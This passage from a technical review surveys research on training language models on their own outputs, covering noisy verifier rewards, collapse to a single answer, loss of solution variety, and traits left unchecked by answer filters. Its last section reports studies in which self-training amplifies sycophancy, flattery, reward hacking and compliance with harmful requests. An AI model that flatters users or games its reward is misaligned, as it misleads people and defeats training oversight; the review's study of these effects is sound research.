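After reviewing 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. Egashira and colleagues' verifier that rewarded "python" is an extreme case of a shared error. Whole training runs with random errors fit the theory less well. In one study in the review, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions reduced a Qwen model's final score on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, whereas shrinkage alone would only have slowed its learning.

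### From one update to a whole run

The agreement between updates is local, so two training runs can still end in different places. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with true labels. On the hardest problems, doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap at step 10. The formula predicts little benefit from doubling, because 256 questions are already well above the 40 or 50 at which the shared signal starts to dominate. Something other than single updates pointing in the wrong direction must therefore explain the gap.

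Small errors may accumulate over many steps. From steps 3 to 11, errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the true-label updates. The sum of the errors grew slightly faster than a random walk. Nine steps are too few to estimate how large the accumulated error would become over several hundred.

The age of the labels also matters. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues replaced the current model's majority labels with the starting model's. The old labels were nearly as accurate (33% right, compared with 35%), but they produced only 63% of the true-label update, compared with 98% for the current labels, and misdirection rose from 0.24 to 0.29. This is a disadvantage for expert iteration, which keeps its labels for a whole round, although Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels made training more stable.

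The argument should apply to the first steps of fine-tuning on majority answers, because fine-tuning and policy gradient methods initially update the model in the same direction on each question. After that, fine-tuning keeps fitting the same accepted solutions, which are all wrong on questions where the majority answer is wrong. The experiments do not test how well errors cancel in this case. They involved training only one model, for at most 26 steps, and the measurements use raw gradients, which the optimiser rescales before updating the parameters.

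Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested wrong labels over longer runs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,800 mathematics problems, each labelled with one of the model's own wrong answers. Before training, they removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels because these were right. After three passes, accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 percentage points lower than with correct labels and about the same as with a reward for format alone.

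The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. The model trained repeatedly on the same fixed labels, so the experiment does not contradict the measurements of single updates. At 100%, there were also no correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. The loss at 10% is harder to explain if errors cancel, although the model also had fewer correct labels to learn from.

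### How errors become coherent

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned to answer 1 to every question. In the majority-vote run, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of questions whose true answer is 1. The average reward rose from 1.35 to almost 2, the maximum for an answer that is readable and matches the majority.

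They explain the collapse with a simplified model in which the score of answer k to question x is:

score = w_k · h(x) + b_k

Here h(x) is the network's internal representation of the question and its reasoning, and w_k and b_k are parameters for answer k. Because b_k is the same for every question, an answer that wins the vote on some questions becomes more probable on all questions. Adding 1 to b_k multiplies the odds of answer k by about 2.7. If its probability on another question was 30%, it rises to 54% and answer k now wins the vote there too, which raises b_k further. The update is zero once all samples agree.

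In such a collapse, wrong labels on different questions all raise the same parameter, so the errors become coherent. The proof shows that the process reinforces itself and the collapsed state is stable, but not that every run reaches it. Wilson and colleagues measured coherence only up to step 20, while the collapses described earlier mostly took hundreds of steps, so both findings can be correct. Measuring error coherence throughout a run that collapses would test this explanation.

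To block the shortcut, Ye and colleagues trained only on the tokens of the reasoning and formatting, not those of the final answer. They also rewarded each answer in proportion to its frequency instead of rewarding only the majority answer. Accuracy on their mathematics validation set rose from 53.0% to 64.4% and ended at 63.7%. This supports their explanation, although the change in reward may have contributed to the gain. With ordinary majority voting, a stronger starting model reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8%, then fell to 75.1%.

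Training repeatedly on the same questions can cause a different kind of harm. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) trained three models this way on each benchmark. Across two benchmarks, accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems, while the models learned to solve only 0.7% that they initially could not. On MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of problems for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but on only 0.8% for Qwen3 4B, which already solved most of them.

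A repeated wrong label can push the model's answer to a question in the same direction each time the model trains on it, so its effects add up over time even if they are unrelated to the errors on other questions. The effect is larger on small benchmarks. AIME has only 30 problems, so each label has more influence on its own question than it would in a batch of 256. Lin and colleagues also found that a wrong majority, once established, was rarely corrected.

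However, repetition does not explain why a model collapses across all questions. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compared training sets of different sizes. The model did not collapse on the smallest set, where it saw each question about 600 times, but it did on the largest, where it saw each question only about once. Repetition can make individual wrong answers permanent, but a general collapse seems to require a behavior that is rewarded on many different questions.

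### Coherence and expansion

Expansion and error coherence both describe how correct labels can outweigh wrong ones. Wei and colleagues' expansion theorem relies on correct labels on neighbouring inputs, which a consistent student must label alike, while the coherence argument relies on correct labels on other questions in the batch, which affect the answer through shared parameters.

This comparison is an interpretation, since neither theory is derived from the other. *Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) proposes that similar examples have similar gradients, which reinforce each other when added, and this may connect the two theories. If so, correctly labelled neighbours would contribute especially strongly to the summed gradient. But coherence does not require neighbours to have the same answer, which avoids a major difficulty in applying expansion to written solutions.

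The expansion theorem bounds the final error of a student that fits fixed labels well and answers consistently. The misdirection formula describes a single update and does not bound the final error, so although coherence is easier to apply to language models, it gives a much weaker guarantee.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would form groups of closely related questions and give 20% of all questions wrong labels, in one of three ways:

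| Placement of the wrong labels | Prediction from expansion | Prediction from coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered across groups, with unrelated errors | Corrected | Corrected |
| Concentrated in a few groups, with different errors in each | Not corrected where a whole group is wrong | Largely corrected if the groups' errors cancel |
| Scattered across groups, with the same mistake everywhere | Corrected | Not corrected, and the mistake may spread |

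The second and third arrangements are the informative ones. The groups would need to be far enough apart that correct labels could not spread between them through chains of neighbours. The researchers would also have to measure how closely the errors align, because wrong labels that look unrelated might still change the parameters in similar ways. A run that rewarded only the format would show how much of any improvement came from the correct labels.

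## Effects of repeated rounds on variety and unchecked traits

Repeated rounds can make a model's answers less varied even if the verifier makes no mistakes. The ideal update can't explain a loss of variety among accepted answers, because it never changes the ratio between the probabilities of two accepted answers to the same question. The cause must be something the ideal update leaves out, such as small samples, methods that many questions share, or a filter that keeps some acceptable answers more often than others.

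### Sampling drift

Suppose a model solves a question by two equally good methods, each half the time, and every round trains it on four accepted solutions. In the first round, the four solutions split evenly between the methods only 37.5% of the time. If the new model reproduces the proportions in its sample, any uneven split carries over to the next round, and nothing pushes the proportions back toward one half.

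Population geneticists call this the Wright–Fisher process and use it to describe how a gene variant spreads or disappears by chance. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) applies it to models trained on their own text. If a method has a share μ of the accepted solutions and each round uses M of them, its share after one round is still μ on average, with a variance of μ(1 − μ)/M. The method disappears in that round with probability (1 − μ)^M, and later rounds cannot bring it back.

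One way to measure variety is the probability that two solutions from the model use different methods. Suppose each solution from the new model copies one of its M training samples at random. Two solutions copy the same sample with probability 1/M, in which case they use the same method. Otherwise they copy two independent samples from the old model. Each round therefore multiplies the probability that two solutions use different methods by 1 − 1/M.

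| Accepted solutions per round | Start | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 2% | 0.05% |
| 4 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 3% |
| 10 | 50% | 45% | 30% | 17% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 48% | 45% |

Eventually only one method remains. Each method's chance of being that one equals its starting share, so a correct but rare method usually disappears.

How fast this happens in a language model depends on what the model learns from each solution. If it learns a separate preference for every question, M is the number of accepted solutions to that question, which is often below ten. If it learns one preference shared by a thousand questions, M is in the thousands and drift hardly matters over a few rounds. Real models probably fall between these cases. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes them as Wright–Fisher drift plus a measurable bias, so some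 methods may also become more common because of that bias, not only by chance.

Restarting each round from the original weights does not stop the drift, because the training samples still come from the latest model. Keeping old data slows the drift. In Riis's formula, replacing half of the data instead of all of it cuts the variance added per round to a quarter, for the same number of new samples.

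### Model collapse

Without a filter, only sampling drift and fitting errors change the model. Rare words, facts and phrasings disappear first. A phrasing that the model produces once in 10,000 samples on average has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 10,000. Model collapse usually happens this way. Riis illustrates it with a model that predicts each word of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction from the two before it. As the model trained on its own output over ten rounds, rare word combinations vanished and its text became more generic.

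Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested repetition on full language models by continuing to pretrain OLMo-2 models on their own text for several rounds. Naive repetition improved neither perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, nor performance on other tasks, regardless of model size. They suggest that successful self-improvement probably depends on outside intelligence that people build into the procedure. That seems too strong as a general rule, since sharpening raised accuracy in Huang and colleagues' experiments without any outside information, although sharpening, unlike naive repetition, selects among the model's answers.

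### Filters that prefer some good answers

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study filters that favour some outputs by degree. Their motivating case is an image generator that offers four pictures, from which a user picks one to enlarge. The chosen pictures end up in the next model's training data. In their theory, the user picks one of K outputs with probability proportional to e^r(y), where r(y) is the reward of output y. When K is large, one exact round gives:

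p_new(y) = p(y) · e^r(y) / (average of e^r under p)

Suppose two correct solutions start out equally likely, but their rewards differ by 0.1, perhaps because one is slightly shorter. Each round multiplies the odds of the higher-reward solution by about 1.11, so the odds reach 2.7 to 1 after ten rounds and 148 to 1 after fifty. If each choice is between only two options, the logarithm of the odds grows about half as fast.

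Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least:

(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / e^r*

Here r* is the highest reward the starting model can reach. The average reward keeps rising until the outputs no longer differ in reward. If the starting model gives the top-reward outputs some probability, the final model is the starting model restricted to those outputs. They keep their original proportions, as in the ideal update, where all accepted answers are tied.

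For large K, t rounds have the same effect as maximising the reward with a penalty of strength 1/t for moving away from the starting model. If every round includes a fixed share of real data, the model stays within a bounded distance of the real distribution, and the expected value of e^r still ends up higher than in the real data. Both results assume fixed preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change along with the model, which adds the risk that they drift.

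Developers introduce a graded preference whenever they keep the shortest or highest-scoring correct solution. Gu and colleagues did this deliberately in their proof-shortening loop, but in other cases the preference may be unintended.

### Methods shared between questions

Suppose method A solves 80% of the questions and only method B solves the other 20%. The model cannot distinguish the two kinds of question, so it picks A or B with the same probabilities for every question, initially one half each. A's solutions pass four times as often as B's, so if developers pool all the accepted solutions and train on them, each round multiplies the odds of A by four.

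| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of method A | 50% | 80% | 94% | 98% | 99.6% |
| Solved in one try | 50% | 68% | 76% | 79% | 80% |
| Solved within 32 tries | 100% | 100% | 97% | 88% | 82% |

Training on the same number of accepted solutions for every question would avoid most of this loss. A would then supply 80% of the data in every round, so its share would stop at 80%. The model would solve 68% of questions in one try and nearly all of them within 32 tries, as long as each question kept producing accepted solutions.

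Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves a general version of this trade-off for reinforcement learning. If each method solves some questions that no other method solves, any update that raises average accuracy must lower the success rate on at least one question. The trade-off requires questions to share methods, because exact training with a separate policy for each question would never lower the success rate on any of them. It also disappears if one method is at least as good as the others on every question. Even when each method is the best on some question, a near-generalist may be able to replace the others without any loss.

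Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve. The theorem supports this only for a fixed list of methods with fixed success rates. It does not cover a model that learns a better method or learns to recognise which method a question needs.

### One try and many tries

The evidence on this trade-off comes mostly from reinforcement learning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training with a verifier on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better for small k, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage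 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

With so many attempts, a model might reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to GSM8K problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The starting model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. They conclude that current reinforcement learning mainly raises the frequency of solutions the model could already produce. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

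Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the decline but dispute what it implies. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its success rate is probably around 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers less varied. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 epochs, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would therefore have avoided most of the loss in pass@256 with almost no reduction in pass@1.

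Some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts also became solvable, although a larger number went from solved to unsolved. This is weak evidence of new ability, because even 256 attempts can miss a rare success. Stronger evidence comes from an intervention in which updating the model only on problems with no correct attempt among eight raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. Such updates can only make observed wrong answers less likely. Fine-tuning on accepted solutions cannot use these problems, because they supply no training data.

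*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the damage on problems that the starting model rarely solves. A small sample may contain no correct solutions, and training can then commit the model to a wrong approach before a correct one appears. With a correct verifier, fine-tuning on accepted solutions would skip such a problem, although training on other problems could still change the model's answer to it.

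### Fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Pass@k depends only on how often a model is right, so it cannot reveal a drop from ten different correct solutions to one. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) therefore measured variety separately in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,500 GSM8K problems, either with GRPO or by fine-tuning on the shortest correct solution among eight. They ran each method three times, but the measure of word sequences below covers only two runs per method.

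| | Fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pass@1 | 57.1% | 63.4% |
| GSM8K, pass@8 | 91.0% | 91.4% |
| GSM8K, pass@32 | 97.2% | 96.9% |
| Change in distinct final answers per problem | +0.56 | −1.30 |
| Share of distinct three-word sequences in correct solutions | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Fine-tuning made the answers more varied and GRPO made them less so. Most of the difference in the variety of final answers reflects accuracy, because a model that makes more mistakes gives a wider range of answers. Accuracy does not explain the difference in variety among correct solutions, which remained when Rath and colleagues cut all solutions to the same length.

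But fine-tuning also lowered pass@1 by 1 or 2 points from the starting model, while GRPO raised it by about 5. On the harder MATH problems, neither method significantly improved on the starting model at any number of attempts, and fine-tuning was about 3 points worse with up to four attempts. The experiment shows that training a model on its own correct solutions need not reduce variety. However, it is poor evidence about successful expert iteration, because the loop did not improve the model here.

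Two successful loops had more favorable results. Gu and colleagues got higher best-of-32 results on long proofs after expert iteration alone than after adding reinforcement learning. During the reinforcement learning run, single-attempt results gradually caught up with best-of-32 results, which hardly improved. In *OProver*, success within 32 attempts rose over successive rounds, though that system also added retrieved proofs and error messages. New material may make the difference. The *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025), on agents that operate phone apps, credits accepted samples with closing the gap between one attempt and many, and newly collected examples with raising the limit on what many attempts can achieve.

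Theory does not settle which method should narrow a model more. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, predict that STaR makes the most common correct solution displace all the others, while GRPO preserves the proportions of correct solutions except for random drift. Rath and colleagues measured more narrowing with GRPO than with fine-tuning, although their fine-tuning procedure differed from STaR.

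The prediction for STaR also differs from the ideal update because it assumes gradual training instead of a perfect fit in every round. In the four-solution example, suppose each solution has its own score and training takes one gradient step of size 1 towards the accepted answers. The scores of the two correct solutions rise by 0.57 and 0.28, so the ratio of their probabilities grows from 2 to about 2.7. Training to a perfect fit would bring the ratio back to 2, but if developers stop early and draw new samples, the next round starts from 2.7. Incomplete fitting can therefore favour the leading solution even with unlimited samples and a yes-or-no filter.

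### Removing noise and forgetting signal

Discarding part of what a model has learned can also help if that part is mostly noise. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) calculate the balance between removing noise and losing signal for repeated ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large weights. The formulas below are for the limit as the penalty approaches zero. The first model fits n noisy labels, and each later model fits the previous model's unfiltered labels for n new inputs.

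There are more features than the n examples, so each fit determines the weights in only n directions and sets their components in all other directions to zero. This mostly preserves the weights in directions where the inputs vary strongly, but noise shrinks faster because it is spread over all directions.

Suppose the true signal has length 1 and lies along one direction with variance s, while every other direction has variance 1. Let τ be the number of features divided by n, minus 1, and σ² the variance of the label noise. The expected error after t rounds is the sum of two parts:

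signal error = s · [1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t + 1)]²

noise error = (previous noise error)/(1 + τ) + τ · s^(2t + 1)/(s + τ)^(2t + 2)

The noise error starts at σ²/τ + τs/(s + τ)². The table uses s = 25, σ² = 1 and twice as many features as examples, so τ = 1.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal error | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 1.10 | 3.07 |
| Noise error | 1.04 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
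| Total | 1.07 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 1.18 | 3.11 |

The error falls and then rises, reaching its minimum after two rounds. At that point, the model still has 89% of the signal. A signal along a direction with variance 2 would have shrunk to 30%, so repeated rounds remove weak features first, much as sampling drift removes rare solutions first. The best number of rounds increases with label noise. If there are at least as many examples as features, each fit reproduces the previous model exactly, so repetition has no effect.

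Wu and colleagues found a similar curve for a deep network on CIFAR-10 images with moderate label noise, while with heavier noise the improvement lasted for more rounds. They also derived an estimate of the best stopping round that uses the original labelled data instead of a separate test set. They proved that it works for the linear model, but left filtered pseudo-labels to future work. When a language model peaks after two or three rounds, the curve may look the same but have a different cause, such as the model running out of new solutions to learn from.

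### Traits the filter does not check

A filter for correct answers ignores tone, flattery and political bias. Under the ideal update, such a trait changes only if it is related to acceptance:

new odds of the trait = old odds × (acceptance rate with the trait)/(acceptance rate without it)

If 10% of answers flatter the user, and flattering answers pass the filter 60% of the time compared with 50% for the others, the share of flattering answers rises to 11.8% after one round. It reaches 41% after ten rounds if the model learns flattery as a general habit and the pass rates stay the same on new questions. If the pass rates are equal, the share stays at 10%, apart from random drift. Developers can measure both pass rates before training.

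*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tests loops in which nothing selects for or against a trait. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) The researchers gave each model one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism, misanthropy and harmful advice. Each model then answered open-ended requests for advice, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the initial model on those answers. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

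The traits mostly stayed level or faded. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples and later models on 30 or 40, but with 26 initial examples it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. When Roe and colleagues repeated the 24-example case ten times with new random seeds, the trait never grew again. Flattery grew again in five of ten repeats from the same first model, but in none when they also retrained the first model. In a version that used free-form documents instead of answers, traits grew in 12 of 270 trials. The growth usually came with incoherent text, such as replies made almost entirely of emojis.

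Direct preference optimisation gave a different result. In each cycle, Roe and colleagues trained the latest model to prefer its own answers to the initial model's. Some traits then grew reliably, often while the text stayed fairly coherent. Restarting from the initial model in each cycle mostly prevented this. This kind of preference training keeps pushing a model further from the initial model, whereas copying gives it a target to match. The scores use only 12 questions per trait, so they could miss small changes.

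In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) found that a single round can strengthen a fault. They trained 108 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to each have one of four known faults. They then applied seven methods that make a model's answers more consistent, for example by training the model on the most confident of three answers or on its own revised drafts. The table shows the share of cases, across all methods, in which the fault became less frequent, so 50% would mean no overall tendency.

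| Fault | Runs in which it became less frequent |
|---|---|
| Cheating on the stated task (reward hacking) | 63% |
| Broad harmful behaviour learned from narrow examples | 72% |
| Reliance on misleading clues | 50% |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer (sycophancy) | 25% |

A control run by Africa and Mani helps reconcile the two studies. They trained models on one unselected answer per question, as in Roe and colleagues' copying loop, and sycophancy fell by 0.7 percentage points. It rose by 4.2 points with the most confident answers and by 7.8 points with revised drafts. Choosing or revising answers therefore seems to strengthen sycophancy, while plain copying does not. Ordinary rejection sampling, in which an outside reward model chose the answers, also raised sycophancy and reduced the first two faults in the table.

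Selection probably explains only part of the changes. In most cases, the scores used to choose answers were only weakly related to the faults, and cheating declined about as much with one candidate answer as with several. Africa and Mani attribute most of the changes to a general shift in the training answers. They also suggest that sycophancy survives because it is a uniform habit, whereas cheating takes many forms that don't reinforce each other. The starting model also matters. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction tuning but hardly changed in the tuned versions, and Roe and colleagues used tuned models for their advice experiments.

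Africa and Mani also measured compliance with harmful requests, which none of the methods targeted. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores increased in 489 of 494 runs. Some of this increase may come from fine-tuning itself, since further training can make a model refuse less often even when nobody selects the answers.
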